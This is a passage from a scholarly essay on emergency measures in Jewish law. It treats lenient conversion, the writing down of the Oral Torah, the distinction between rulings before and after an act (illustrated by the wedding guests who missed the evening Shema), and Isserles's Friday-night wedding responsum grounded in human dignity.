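### Conversion as an emergency

Yuter wanted rabbis to use the power on a much larger scale. Hundreds of thousands of people had moved to Israel from the former Soviet Union, and many who were not Jewish under religious law wished to convert. Strict Orthodox courts accepted only converts who would keep all the commandments, which most of the immigrants did not intend to. Yuter proposed that courts relax their standards to prevent widespread intermarriage, as long as the conversions remained technically correct.

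He relied on a responsum of Maimonides about a Jewish man who was living with his gentile slave. By law the man had to send her away. Maimonides ruled that if the court could not make him do this, he should free her, which made her Jewish, and marry her. The Mishnah forbids such a marriage, though it does not make the couple separate if they have already married. Maimonides justified the breach with a verse from Psalms, "it is time to act for the Lord", which rabbis read as permission to set a law aside to save the law. Maimonides thought the alternative was worse because the children of a gentile woman would not be Jewish.

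David Hoffmann, a German rabbi, reasoned in the same way about a woman who wanted to convert and marry a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent, who may not marry a convert. He allowed the conversion because the couple would live together even without it, but he would not let a rabbi perform the wedding.

Other Orthodox rabbis disputed both the facts and the extent of rabbinic authority. Mendel Kirshbaum argued that if Orthodox courts refused these candidates, non-Orthodox rabbis would convert them and do more damage. Yaakov Breish replied that such conversions are worthless and that everyone knows it, so Orthodox courts would gain nothing by taking part in a sin. Yaakov Avigdor denied that rabbis without the ancient ordination had any discretion to accept a candidate whose commitment was in doubt. Yuter considers this a very novel claim because Maimonides plainly used such discretion.

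Yuter has the stronger argument about authority, but his use of the responsum is more doubtful. Maimonides was dealing with one couple whom he could not separate. Yuter infers that the threat of a single intermarriage is enough to justify suspending the law, and then applies this to a whole country. Since some Jews will always want to marry gentiles, the emergency would never end on this reasoning, and the relaxed standard would become permanent.

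A conversion is also permanent, even if the policy behind it is temporary. To restore the repeated prayer, a court only has to tell people to stay in their seats next week, but if it decides that the time for lenient conversions has passed, it must also decide what to do about existing converts and their children. Abraham mentions a religious court in Ashdod that rejected conversions overseen by the Israeli rabbi Haim Druckman, returning thousands of people to the status of gentiles.

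## Writing down the Oral Torah: an emergency measure that never ended

Rheins's example of an emergency ruling that became permanent was the decision to write down the Oral Torah. The rabbis had forbidden writing it down, and the Talmudic passages that excuse doing so set no date for going back to memorizing it. It is less clear who made the decision, when, or whether anyone at the time thought of it as temporary.

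### The ban on writing

In Exodus 34:27 God tells Moses to write "these words" and says that he has made a covenant with Israel according to them. The Hebrew for "according to" literally means "by the mouth of". Rabbi Judah bar Nahmani, Resh Lakish's spokesman, concluded from the verse that nobody may recite by heart what God gave in writing or write down what God gave orally. The school of Rabbi Ishmael based the ban on writing on the word "these", reasoning that Moses could write these words but not the laws that go with them. Hadran's *Gittin 60* has both teachings, along with Rabbi Yohanan's opinion that God made the covenant only for the sake of what is passed on orally.

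Rabbi Yohanan also spoke about the ban more harshly. In the translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Temurah 14b*, he compares people who write down the laws to people who burn the Torah, and says that anyone who learns from their books receives no reward.

None of these passages gives a practical reason for the ban, and scholars have not found a satisfactory one, according to a note to the Soncino translation reprinted in Sefaria's *Torah from Sinai*. The Jewish Link (2025) suggests that oral teaching kept several interpretations open. If an authoritative book had said that the fruit in Eden was a fig, readers might have thought no other answer was possible, and the same could happen with a point of law.

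### A storybook on the Sabbath

Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish nevertheless used to read a book of *aggada*, the rabbis' stories and sermons, on the Sabbath. This is awkward, because Rabbi Yohanan had made the comparison with burning the Torah and Resh Lakish's own spokesman had taught the ban.

Gittin mentions this habit while discussing another kind of book, a scroll containing only the passages from the Prophets that synagogues read after the Torah portion on the Sabbath. Rabbah and Rav Yosef forbade reading from these scrolls because scribes were supposed to copy each prophetic book whole. Gittin rejects their ruling, citing the example of Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish. They had read a book that should not have been written, but people could not manage without such books, and Gittin justifies the exception with Psalm 119:126, "It is time to act for the Lord; they have nullified your Torah."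 It applies the same verse to the scrolls because many congregations could not obtain a complete set of the Prophets.

In its plain sense, the verse is a complaint that people have broken God's law. Gottlieb, in *Time to Act for Hashem*, explains that Rabbi Natan swapped its halves to make it an instruction to nullify the Torah when it is time to act for the Lord. Gottlieb finds it odd that a power to set aside real prohibitions rests on a reading that almost contradicts the verse.

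The editors did not accept need as a reason for every incomplete scroll. Abaye asked Rabbah whether one may write out a single portion of the Torah for a child to learn from, since a complete Torah is not always possible. Rabbah said no. The reason given is "because we do not write", which a note in the Soncino *Babylonian Talmud* takes to mean that the rule is a tradition with no reason behind it. However, one early opinion had allowed the child's scroll if the writer meant to finish it, and Rabbi Judah had allowed writing Genesis as far as the generation of the flood.

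The verse comes up again in Temurah, in a discussion of a letter that was never sent. Rav Dimi had worked out how to reconcile two teachings about whether priests may offer wine on the altar at night, and he would have sent his solution by letter if he had found someone to carry it. The editors objected that he was not allowed to write it down. They answered that perhaps a new point is different, and cited the two rabbis and their book. In Posen Library's *Writing Down the Oral Torah*, the rabbis' reason is that it is better to uproot a single law than to let Israel forget the Torah.

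The Talmud uses this verse to permit a book of stories, a scroll of readings, and perhaps a letter about a new point, but neither passage uses it to permit a written Mishnah.

### Why Judah compiled the Mishnah

Maimonides describes the origin of the Mishnah in the introduction to his code, which Sefaria's *Introduction to Rabbinic Literature Part 1* prints with a translation. In every generation after Moses, he writes, the head of the court or a prophet kept private notes of what his teachers had told him and taught from memory in public. Other scholars kept notes too, but nobody composed a work for teaching the Oral Torah publicly until Judah the Prince compiled the Mishnah.

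According to Maimonides, Judah changed this because students were becoming fewer, new troubles kept arising, Rome was growing stronger, and Jews were scattering to the ends of the earth. He wanted one text that everyone could have, learn quickly and not forget. He taught the Mishnah in public for the rest of his life, and all Israel wrote it down.

OU Torah's *Emergency Halachic Measures* calls the writing of the Mishnah perhaps the most notable use of the verse from Psalms. But Maimonides does not cite the verse in his account of Judah, or say that Judah was suspending a ban. If scholars had always kept written notes, what was new was that a whole people studied from the same text.

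Maimonides then gives much the same reason for writing his own code as he gave for Judah's book. After the editing of the Talmud, he writes, Jews scattered even further, armies blocked the roads, and fewer people studied. The heads of the Babylonian academies wrote explanations and short codes for people who could not follow the Talmud. By the twelfth century, when Maimonides lived, few people understood even these, so he wrote a code so that readers would need no other book on Jewish law.

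Chernick's *The Epistle of R. Sherira Gaon* describes an older account that differs on whether Judah compiled the Mishnah in a time of upheaval. Sherira, the head of a Babylonian academy, answered questions in 986 or 987 from the Jews of Kairouan, in Tunisia, about how the Mishnah came into being. He thought the upheavals had come earlier, with the destruction of the Temple and a failed revolt in the 130s, and that Judah compiled the Mishnah during a time of peace with Rome. COJS's *Iggeret Rav Sherira Gaon 3* translates his phrase for Judah's days as "an opportune time".

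In both accounts, Judah is trying to save traditions from being lost. Sherira's timing is more plausible, since a large editorial project is easier in peaceful times. But it makes the compilation look less like an emergency ruling and more like a repair that had to wait until conditions allowed it.

### Did he write it down?

The Jews of Kairouan also asked whether the Mishnah was an oral or a written work. According to Chernick, in the version of Sherira's letter that scholars consider most authoritative, he replied that Judah organised it orally. The Mishnah Project (2014), a blog, lists the same letter among the sources holding that Judah wrote the Mishnah down. The disagreement probably arises because the letter survives in two versions, which Posen Library's *Epistle* calls "French" and "Spanish".

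Maimonides, Meiri and the eleventh-century Spanish scholar Samuel ha-Nagid all thought that Judah wrote down the Mishnah. So did Nissim ben Jacob of Kairouan, whose father had received Sherira's letter.

Each of these writers had a stake in the question. Sherira was defending the rabbis against the Karaites, Jews who rejected rabbinic tradition and regarded the Mishnah as a recent human invention. He also wanted Kairouan to go on sending money and questions to Babylonia. His academy claimed to pass on the authentic tradition by word of mouth, which gave it some reason to favour an oral Mishnah. Maimonides had some reason to favour a written one, since he had written a code for everyone.

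Modern scholars have tended to date the writing later. The Israeli philologist Yaakov Sussmann argued that the rabbis meant the word "oral" literally and did not study from written copies of the Mishnah or the Talmud. Ancient Jew Review describes research at the Hebrew University that began with a scholar named Rosenthal. Librarians and editors catalogued and compared the manuscripts of the Babylonian Talmud, and the differences in wording suggested that students were still passing the text on by mouth through the Geonic period, which ended in the eleventh century.

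In *Becoming the People of the Talmud*, Fishman argues that the Talmud became dominant in Jewish study and practice only in the late eleventh and early twelfth centuries, because it was written down. Sephardic Jews thought it had been written down early, while Ashkenazi Jews dated the writing later. The historian Haym Soloveitchik reviewed the book harshly in *The People of the Book* (Jewish Review of Books). Fishman's reply, *People of the Talmud*, quotes his hope that the book would sink "under the weight of its own insufficiencies". Jewish Philosophy Place's *Authority of Authority, prt. II (The Talmud & Talya Fishman)* (2013) prefers a calmer review by a scholar named Marcus, and thinks that the errors Marcus found do not undermine her main thesis.

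That quarrel is mostly about when Jews began to live by the Talmud. The manuscript evidence matters more here. If students were still reciting the Talmud centuries after Rabbi Yohanan, no single court suspended the ban on a particular day. People gradually wrote more, and Shatzmiller (2011) points out in *The Transformation of Oral Law into Written Law* that by the High Middle Ages they had innumerable written copies despite the ban.

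### Why nobody went back

Maimonides did not let courts make an emergency measure permanent, and Gottlieb takes Rashi to mean that nullifying the Torah for the Lord's sake is a single event, after which things return to normal. Writing down the Oral Torah does not fit this description because the practice never ended, and there are at least three ways to explain this.

One explanation for the continued writing is that the emergency never ended. People have always been liable to forget, and Maimonides could point to new wars and dispersions in each period. The Hasidic rabbi of Kotzk remarked that not everything has yet been written, and The Jerusalem Post's *Why is it ever okay to write down oral Jewish law?* takes him to mean that the writing down is still going on. But if forgetting alone is an emergency, then one has always existed, even in the centuries when the rabbis kept the ban on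 writing.

This explanation works better if writing itself prolonged the danger. People who have books stop memorising. A court that wanted to restore the ban would have to train a generation of reciters before it took the books away, and in the meantime it would risk losing the teachings the books had saved. Restoring the ban would therefore be more dangerous than continuing to write, even if the original threat had passed.

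The ban may instead have always been narrow, so that most writing needed no justification. Judah bar Nahmani's words are literally about "saying" things in writing, which the Soncino translators render as reciting them from a written text. On that reading, a teacher could not read the law out to his class but could keep notes at home, as Maimonides thought scholars had always done. Medieval commentators did narrow the companion rule against reciting scripture by heart. To explain how people could still recite psalms, the Tosafot said that the rule covers only the Five Books of Moses, and only a person reciting on behalf of others.

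A narrow ban may explain the private notes, but it does not explain why anyone cited the verse. The editors of the Talmud thought even Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish needed an excuse, although the two seem to have been reading only to themselves. Rabbi Yohanan's remark about burning the Torah also applies to people who write, whatever they do with the book afterwards.

The discussion in Gittin best fits the explanation that people changed their practice and rabbis justified it afterwards. The editors start from the fact that two great rabbis read such a book, and look for a reason to permit it. Temurah attributes the reason to the two rabbis themselves, but in Gittin the editors supply it. They then use it to approve a scroll that synagogues were apparently already using. When Abaye asks about the child's scroll, which need could have justified equally well, the answer is that we do not write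 such scrolls. In these cases, existing practice seems to have mattered more than the degree of need.

It is also odd that rabbis who warned students not to learn law from a deed made law this way. Perhaps the editors trusted that the two men had not acted carelessly, or could not bring themselves to say that they had sinned every Sabbath.

The practice of writing probably came first, and once people stopped memorising, it could not be reversed. An emergency measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, if nobody says in advance when it will end and people come to depend on it before anyone asks.

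### Other times to act

Later rabbis applied the verse to much smaller matters. OU Torah gives the example that a person should not normally take money for performing a commandment, but communities pay cantors to lead prayers and watchers to sit with the dead until burial. The justification is that sometimes nobody will do these jobs unpaid. Here too the remedy may prolong the need, because people are less likely to volunteer for a job that others are paid to do.

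Maimonides forbade scholars to study full-time if it meant living on charity. Joseph Karo, in his commentary on Maimonides' code, and the later authority known as the *Shach* allowed it because the need for advanced scholars was so great. The Talmud permits translating the Bible only into Greek, but rabbis now permit any language, since most Jews could not otherwise read it. Feinstein allowed coeducational schools where there was no alternative. An older ruling, in *Sefer Hasidim*, let women disguise themselves as men to avoid attack, despite the law against cross-dressing. That permission is easier to end than the others, because a woman can change her clothes when she reaches a safe town.

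The twentieth-century decisor Yehiel Yaakov Weinberg, whom Gottlieb quotes, wrote that only the sages of the Talmud had the power to decide when it is time to act and what may be nullified. He worried that individuals would decide for themselves. Read strictly, his rule would also exclude Karo and Feinstein, so either they thought the sages had already given the permission they were applying or they did not accept so strict a limit.

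Maimonides himself relied on the verse when he wrote the *Guide*, which explains mysteries such as Ezekiel's vision of the chariot. The Mishnah restricts teaching these mysteries even more tightly than it restricts teaching the laws on forbidden sexual relations. Moshe Halbertal, a historian of Jewish thought, discusses Maimonides' decision in *Concealment and Revelation* (2007), together with the early kabbalists, whose mystical secrets also moved from private teaching into writing. The rabbis wanted everyone to learn the Mishnah's laws, and the worry about writing them down was that they might be misunderstood. Writing down secrets raised a different worry, that a book could reach the readers from whom the rabbis meant to keep them.

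To keep some control, Maimonides scattered his explanations through the *Guide* so that careless readers would miss them. He also solemnly urged his readers not to explain any of it to others, but medieval scholars wrote commentaries on it anyway.

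## The scholars who came home late: before the act, after it, and under pressure

Writing down the Oral Torah met a need that the whole people shared. Jewish law can also allow leniency for one person who has missed a deadline. A well-known example in the Talmud involves two drunk wedding guests.

### Two late nights

The first page of the *Talmud* gives three deadlines for the evening Shema. Rabbi Eliezer allows people to recite it until the end of the first watch of the night, the sages until midnight, and Rabban Gamaliel until dawn. Rabban Gamaliel's sons once came home late from a wedding feast and told him they had not recited it. He said they still had to if dawn had not broken. The Mishnah adds that wherever the sages say "until midnight", a person can perform the commandment until dawn. The sages said midnight to keep people from missing the dawn deadline.

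Brand's *Pt1 Anecdotes in Berakhot* lists this story separately from a similar one a few pages later. Two scholars got drunk at the wedding of Rabbi Joshua ben Levi's son and slept past dawn without reciting the evening Shema, missing all three deadlines. They went to Rabbi Joshua, who told them that Rabbi Simeon bar Yohai was worthy to be relied on in pressing circumstances (*she'at ha-dehak*). Rabbi Simeon held that the evening Shema still counts after dawn. The Torah says to recite these words "when you lie down", and the editors explain that some people are still in bed at that hour.

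If the two guests had asked at three in the morning, Rabbi Joshua would presumably have told them to recite the Shema at once, as Rabban Gamaliel told his sons. He relied on Rabbi Simeon's opinion only because they had already missed Rabban Gamaliel's deadline.

People soon repeated his answer as a general rule. Rabbi Aha bar Hanina reported in Rabbi Joshua's name that the law follows Rabbi Simeon. Rabbi Isaac bar Joseph explained that Rabbi Joshua had never said this, and that people had inferred it from what he told the two guests. People had misread Rav's ruling about the gardeners' spades in the same way. Here the mistake would have given everyone until sunrise.

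### One deed, two answers

Jewish law distinguishes between what a person should do from the outset (*lekhatchila*, "before the act") and what it accepts once she has done something else (*bedi'eved*, "after the fact").

A gardener may not graft one kind of fruit tree onto another, but if he has already done it, he may eat the fruit. Similarly, a cook may not set out to make a meat stew in a dairy pot, but if she has already made one by mistake and the dairy taste left in the pot was stale, her family may eat it.

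Sometimes the law recognises an act without accepting it. A priest may not marry a divorced woman. If he does, the marriage is binding, but he has to end it with a bill of divorce. By contrast, nobody has to get rid of the fruit or the stew.

In *A Priori and After the Fact*, an exchange on Michael Abraham's website, a questioner calls the distinction between before and after the act incoherent. He argues that an act is either forbidden or permitted. In his view, a legal system can excuse someone who had no choice, or forbid an act without punishing it, but it can't treat the same act as forbidden beforehand and permitted afterwards.

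Abraham replies that the two rulings usually concern different things. The prohibition applies to the planting and the permission to the produce. Someone who plants the forbidden mixture has still done wrong and will answer to God for it.

The questioner replies that this does not cover every case. A woman whose husband was lost at sea may be forbidden to remarry, yet allowed to stay with a second husband if she has already married him. Both rulings seem to be about the same marriage. Abraham thinks the difference lies in the evidence, which is too weak to let her remarry but too strong to justify breaking up a marriage. He points out that courts treat evidence this way in money cases. A single witness can oblige a defendant to swear an oath but cannot make him pay. A litigant can sometimes argue that if he were lying he would have told a better lie, which may help him keep money he already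 holds but not win money from somebody else.

Both of Abraham's answers seem right, though for different cases. The evidence about a drowned man is uncertain, but there is no doubt about whether the gardener grafted the tree.

Wozner published a long Hebrew article on the distinction in 2001, well before his work on law that rabbis do not teach. He presented it in the title as a preliminary study of coherence and effectiveness in Jewish law. Ravitsky cites it on the difference between conduct rules and decision rules, which helps with the questioner's objection. A legal system can have both "do not graft" and "the fruit is fit to eat" without contradicting itself, because the first is a rule for the gardener's conduct and the second is for a decisor ruling on a basket of fruit.

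Whether both rules can work at once is a harder question. Rava may have kept quiet about his knife so that people would keep sharpening theirs before the festival. But the rule about the fruit is public, as is the Mishnah's remark that "midnight" really means dawn. A gardener who knows he may eat the fruit has less reason to obey the rule against grafting, and a guest who knows the real deadline has less reason to leave the party.

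### What pressure changes

Decisors have a maxim that pressing circumstances count as after the fact. So a cook whose only pot is a dairy one may sometimes use it for meat on a Friday afternoon. Normally the law would accept her stew only if she had already made it, but because she has no other way to feed her family on the Sabbath, the rabbi permits her to cook it beforehand.

The reasoning behind the maxim is fairly intuitive. A strict answer after the fact means throwing away a dinner, and a strict answer on a Friday afternoon with one pot means having no dinner, which is just as bad for the family.

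The maxim is harder to apply when most rabbis reject the lenient answer. In *Rabbi Shimon Is Worthy*, another exchange on Abraham's website, a questioner asks about Rabbi Joshua's words to the two guests. He reasons that if the law does not follow Rabbi Simeon, the rabbis have decided that Simeon's opponent was right, and he does not see how being in difficulty can change the truth.

The Talmud raises nearly the same objection in tractate Niddah. Judah the Prince once decided a question of menstrual impurity by the lenient opinion of Rabbi Eliezer. "After he remembered", he said that Rabbi Eliezer was worthy to be relied on in pressing circumstances. The editors conclude that the law was still undecided, and that Judah had remembered that many colleagues, not just one, had opposed Rabbi Eliezer. If he had remembered that the law was against Rabbi Eliezer, they reason, he could not have relied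 on his opinion even under pressure.

On the editors' account, a rabbi may follow a minority opinion in time of need, but not one that has been ruled out. This answers the questioner if the deadline for the Shema was still an open question. Shmuel, in Babylonia, ruled that the law follows Rabban Gamaliel, but Rabbi Joshua lived in Palestine at about the same time and may not have thought the matter settled.

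Jewish law has no final court, so it is often unclear whether a later dispute is settled. Broyde and Pill (2020), in *Setting the Table*, describe how Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, a decisor of the late nineteenth century, looked for the answer in the Talmud but found that it often does not establish a single correct rule. In such cases he relied on general rules for resolving doubt. An opinion that loses only because of such a rule has not been refuted, so it makes sense that a rabbi might return to it in an emergency. Epstein also considered how hard each standard would be to keep, but he rarely departed from a broad consensus, even when he thought it was wrong.

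A reader who joined the first exchange on Abraham's website distinguishes two ways of being lenient in cases of need. He recalls Moses Isserles writing that whatever he permits in a case of need is permitted by the basic law. People are normally strict out of respect for other authorities, and in a difficult situation they go back to what the law requires. The reader thinks decisors today usually claim only that the lenient opinion is respectable enough to rely on when being strict would cause great loss, not that they know it is correct.

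On Isserles's account, a family that eats the food takes no risk, while on the newer account it takes a small one, because the strict opinion may be true. The reader adds that someone who really knew the law could not reason in the newer way. He thinks it developed among people who did not consider themselves fit to decide and so could only choose between other people's opinions. This seems plausible, and it makes the newer approach more honest for most rabbis, who would exaggerate if they claimed Isserles's certainty.

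The two wedding guests risked little by relying on Rabbi Simeon. They could fulfill a commandment they would otherwise have missed, and if he was wrong, they had recited some verses for nothing, along with blessings that mention God's name unnecessarily. Relying on a minority opinion to eat doubtful meat is more serious, because if the opinion is wrong, the person has eaten something forbidden.

### From the preferred rule to the tolerated one

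Suppose a man asks a rabbi about an evening Shema he has not yet recited. The rabbi first finds out whether he can still recite it. If it is one in the morning, the man has missed the hour the sages prefer, but he can still fulfill the commandment, so the rabbi only has to tell him to hurry.

If dawn has broken, the rabbi has to decide whether the man can still recite the evening Shema. Rabbi Simeon's opinion would allow it, so the rabbi checks whether anyone has ruled that opinion out and what the man risks by following it. Then he asks why the man is late. Maimonides and Karo both accept an evening Shema between dawn and sunrise only from someone who was prevented from reciting it earlier, for example by drunkenness or illness. Even then, the man leaves out the blessing that asks God to let us lie down in peace, which would be odd at the start of the day. After sunrise, the rabbi has no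 opinion that would allow the recitation.

Some rules allow no leniency even after the act. Hadran's *Berakhot 16* includes the ruling that a person who recites the Shema out of order has not fulfilled the obligation. If he makes a mistake, he goes back to that point and continues from there. This takes only a minute or two, so nobody needs a leniency.

In other cases the defect is so serious that the act cannot be accepted even afterwards. Sefaria's *Drunkenness in the Yerushalmi*, a collection of passages from the Palestinian Talmud, includes Abba bar Rav Huna's ruling on prayer after wine. Someone who has drunk a quartarius, about an eighth of a litre, should not pray, but if he does, his prayer counts as a supplication. Someone who has drunk more should not pray either, and if he does, his prayer is blasphemy. The passage also gives another test, by which a man is drunk if he could not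 speak before a king.

The same passage discusses whether a drunk person may recite grace after meals, and then whether he may recite the Shema. Rabbi Assi thought he could recite grace, because the Torah requires it of people who have eaten their fill, even if they are sleepy. The two wedding guests may have been drunk while the feast was still going on, so reciting the Shema before dawn was not obviously better than reciting it sober afterwards.

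The seriousness of a rule does not always predict whether it has a tolerated version. Planting mixed crops and grafting trees both break Torah law, but under Deuteronomy a person who sows a second kind of seed in his vineyard forfeits the whole crop, while the fruit of a grafted tree is permitted. A gardener could not have worked this out from the reasons for the rules, so he would have to ask.

### Acting first and asking later

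Anyone who knows both rulings can try to exploit them. He could graft the tree without asking and go to the rabbi when the fruit is ripe, and the rabbi would have to tell him that he may eat it.

*Sefer ha-Chinukh*, a medieval Spanish work on the commandments, explains in a passage quoted by Wozner why the Torah always states a prohibition as well as the penalty for breaking it. If the Torah gave only the penalty, anyone willing to suffer it could commit the act without going against God's will, and the commandment would become a kind of commerce. Someone who treats an after-the-fact ruling as permission makes the same mistake of thinking that an act is allowed if he accepts the consequences, and he may face no penalty at all.

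The rabbis' usual safeguard was to deny after-the-fact permission to people who had broken the rule on purpose. Rabbi Judah, for example, never let a person who deliberately cooked on the Sabbath eat the food. Karo's code applies a similar penalty to mixtures. If a little forbidden fat falls into a stew sixty times its volume, the stew is permitted. But nobody may add fat to a stew to dilute it, or add more stew to a mixture that has too little. Anyone who does so deliberately may not eat the stew, nor may the people he did it for, but everyone else may.

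This penalty is well designed because it removes the reason for the trick without wasting the food or punishing a neighbour who had no part in it. It also keeps the ordinary leniency for a cook who really did spill something.

But the rabbis did not impose it everywhere. Maimonides lets even the man who grafted the tree eat its fruit, although he says a court would flog the man for grafting it. Perhaps the rabbis saw less need, since a grafted tree takes years to bear fruit and few people would go to that trouble to get round a rule, whereas a cook can save a pot of stew in a few seconds.

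A penalty of this kind also requires the rabbi to know what the person intended. A study sheet on Sefaria discusses a man who missed a prayer because he was drunk. He chose to drink and must have known that he might miss the prayer, but the *Semak*, a thirteenth-century French handbook, treats this as a mistake and lets him make up the prayer. The sheet finds support for this in the two wedding guests, since Rabbi Joshua let them rely on Rabbi Simeon. They meant to enjoy the wedding, and there is no sign that they meant to miss the Shema. The same reasoning would be less convincing for a man who gets drunk every evening.

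Repetition is also a problem for the cook with one pot. If she never buys another, she will be in pressing circumstances every Friday, and each time she will truthfully say she has nothing else to cook in. A sensible rabbi would let her make this week's dinner and tell her to buy a second pot on Sunday.

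## A Friday-night wedding in Kraków: dignity and financial loss

Moses Isserles, whose glosses made Karo's code usable for Ashkenazi Jews, once performed a wedding after the Sabbath had begun. Rabbinic law forbids this, and people in Kraków complained. Isserles answered them in responsum 125. Lichtenstein (2023) translates and analyses it in *Values in Halakha*; he wrote the analysis in the late 1960s.

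### A dowry one third short

A man who had lost his money arranged a match for his elder daughter and died before the wedding. Her mother's brother took her in, but her other relatives "acted like strangers toward her" (*Responsum*, Posen Library translation). As the wedding approached, she had received none of the dowry they owed her. Neighbouring women told her it would come and that she should get ready, so she immersed in the ritual bath, and on the Friday they veiled her.

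Towards evening the relatives handed over almost a third less than they owed, and the groom refused to marry her. The leaders of the town begged him not to shame her over money, but he would not listen. By the time the two sides agreed, it had been dark for about an hour and a half. Isserles then married them.

A modern reader may feel that she would have been better off without him. Lichtenstein replies that in sixteenth-century Poland people thought almost any husband better than none, and that many marriages that began just as badly turned out well.

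### One opinion against nearly all the others

The Mishnah in tractate Beitzah forbids betrothing a woman on the Sabbath, although the Torah permits it. The Babylonian Talmud explains that the groom might write a document, which Torah law forbids on the Sabbath. The Palestinian Talmud explains that a marriage looks like an acquisition, since the husband gains a right to whatever his wife earns or finds.

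The Mishnah bans betrothal on the Sabbath, listing it among acts that fulfil no commandment. The Gemara objects that a man who marries fulfils the commandment to have children, and answers that the Mishnah means a man who already has a wife and children. Rashi thought the objection concerned only betrothal's place in the list, so the ban applies to everyone. His grandson Rabbenu Tam thought it concerned the ban itself, so a man without children may marry on the Sabbath. Nearly all the medieval authorities read the passage as Rashi did.

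Isserles argued that Rabbenu Tam's reading was better. If the ban covered everyone, he reasoned, the Mishnah should have forbidden betrothal even when it is a commandment, and readers could have inferred that optional betrothal was forbidden too. He admitted that the majority was against him, but held that one may rely on a single authority in pressing circumstances, as Rabbi Joshua's two wedding guests did. He could think of no greater emergency than this one.

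In the passage Isserles quotes, Rabbenu Tam wrote that the rabbis allowed such a betrothal only in a great emergency and that he would not rule this way in practice. Isserles took the last remark to apply only to ordinary cases. Lichtenstein thinks it more likely that Rabbenu Tam was reluctant in every case, but adds that Rabbenu Tam says plainly in the surviving text of his responsa that he would permit such a betrothal in special circumstances. Isserles therefore seems to have been right about Rabbenu Tam, though the sentence he relied on does not prove it.

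He also argued that the reason for the ban had disappeared, because grooms no longer wrote their own marriage contracts. A communal official wrote them all, usually on the morning of the wedding or long before the ceremony, so that no groom would have to reveal that he could not write his own. Medieval commentators had reasoned similarly about clapping and dancing, which the rabbis banned on the Sabbath in case someone repaired a musical instrument. They allowed dancing because ordinary people no longer knew how to repair instruments.

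This argument would allow weddings on every Sabbath, even without an emergency, and Isserles did not want that. It also works only if the Babylonian Talmud's reason is the right one, because the other reason, that a marriage looks like an acquisition, applied as much in Kraków as in Palestine. Lichtenstein finds the reasoning shaky and suspects that Isserles did too, since he immediately went back over all his other arguments.

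Some critics would accept a betrothal on the Sabbath but not the bridal canopy, the second stage of a Jewish wedding, which gives the husband his rights over his wife's income. Karo had taken this view. Isserles answered that if people may betroth on the Sabbath for the sake of having children, they have even more reason to complete the marriage, since a betrothed couple may not yet live together.

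### Which rules yield to dignity

Besides relying on Rabbenu Tam, Isserles argued that the bride's disgrace would override the ban even if it applied to this groom. She had already immersed and put on the veil, and local brides did not wait in their veils until a Sunday wedding. In the translation that Jacob and Zemer print, he writes that the shame would have stayed with her for life and set her apart from other girls.

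His authority was the Talmud's maxim that human dignity overrides a prohibition in the Torah. The rabbis examine it in tractate Berakhot, beginning with a contrary ruling. A man who discovers in the street that his clothes contain the forbidden mixture of wool and linen must take them off there and then, because "there is neither wisdom, nor understanding, nor counsel against the Lord". The rabbis then cite several cases in which people set a rule aside for someone's honour, and explain why none of them contradicts this ruling.

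Priests must avoid impurity from the dead, but Rabbi Elazar bar Tzadok, a priest, recalled leaping over coffins to greet a king. Sefaria's *Human Dignity In The Talmud* includes his remark that priests did this even for gentile kings. Sefaria's *Swimming in the Sea of Talmud* explains that most coffins have a handbreadth of empty space inside, which stops the impurity, so the priests broke no Torah law. The rabbis extended the ban to these coffins because some others lack the space, but they did not apply the extension to people greeting kings.

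In another case, people accompanying mourners home follow them along an impure path out of respect. My Jewish Learning's *Berakhot 19* cites this to show how much the rabbis cared about the bereaved, but here too the path was impure only under rabbinic law.

Rav bar Sheva proposed limiting the maxim to the verse about not turning aside from the judges' verdict. His colleagues laughed, because that verse is in the Torah like any other. Rav Kahana told them not to laugh at a great man. He explained that the rabbis' own rules rest on this verse, and that the rabbis had waived those rules where a person's dignity was at stake. On his account, the maxim is much narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to rabbinic rules.

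Two Torah laws do give way to dignity, and the rabbis explain why neither supports a wider rule. The Torah requires a person who finds lost property to return it, but an elder need not lead a lost animal home if doing so would be beneath his dignity. According to Sefaria's *Human Dignity in a Halachic Context*, the verse itself makes this exception. The law also concerns property, and the rabbis would not infer from a property rule that a person may break a ritual law.

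A harder case is a man on his way to offer the Passover lamb who finds a corpse with nobody to bury it. He must bury it, even though this makes him impure and prevents him from bringing the lamb. Sefaria's *Balancing law and human dignity* explains that he only "sits and refrains". Burying the corpse is not a sin for him but leaves him unable to perform a commandment, whereas a man who keeps wearing wool and linen is breaking a prohibition the whole time. Against Rav Hisda, Rabbah used the same distinction to allow the rabbis to tell people not to blow the ram's horn on the Sabbath.

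Dignity can excuse a person from performing a commandment of the Torah and can allow him to actively break a rabbinic rule, but it does not let him actively break Torah law. Cost can also excuse him from a commandment, since nobody has to spend more than a fifth of what he owns to perform one. *Kevod HaBeriyos*, an essay on dignity in The Jewish Link, an Orthodox newspaper, cites this limit. The comparison makes sense because many people would rather lose a fifth of their savings than be seriously humiliated.

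The distinction between acting and refraining can produce odd results. A man wearing a coat of forbidden mixed fabric must take it off, even in the market, while a man on his way to the Temple may miss the Passover offering. Yet the Torah punishes neglecting that offering without good reason far more severely than wearing such a coat. The rabbis were classifying ways of disobeying a command, and its seriousness did not decide the matter.

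Marrying the orphan that night was an act, but it broke only a rabbinic rule, so her dignity could override it. If the official had not yet written her marriage contract, he could not have written it that night, even to spare her disgrace, because biblical law forbids writing on the Sabbath. There was an earlier case of dignity overriding a rabbinic Sabbath rule. When a corpse lay in a place called Drukeret on a Sabbath, a rabbi let people carry it out into an area where only rabbinic law forbids carrying.

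Isserles also worried that the match might collapse. During the quarrel, people already wanted to remove the bride's veil. The Talmud allows some departures from the law for the sake of peace between husband and wife, and he extended this to an engaged couple. He cited earlier decisors who had let a childless man in mourning marry after seven days instead of thirty. He had found at least six grounds, and in Lichtenstein's view he may not have thought any one of them was enough by itself.

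### How far the permission goes

Isserles ends by urging people to hurry on a Friday so that the problem does not arise. He writes that if they have done everything possible, night has fallen, and there is reason to fear disgrace or a broken match, whoever is lenient "has lost nothing". He may enjoy the Sabbath in peace, and the commandment will atone for him if he acted for the sake of Heaven. The promise of atonement is odd if he has done nothing wrong, and Lichtenstein reads it as a sign of lingering doubt about whether the ruling was legally sound.

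The conditions would exclude a couple who just preferred a Friday-night party, and a family that carelessly started haggling an hour before sunset. They may not exclude relatives who haggle late on purpose. The approach of the Sabbath helped the orphan's relatives, because sending her home became more embarrassing and the groom came under more pressure to accept a smaller sum. But if everyone knows that the rabbi will perform the wedding after dark, there is less pressure to settle by then, and both sides can keep arguing.

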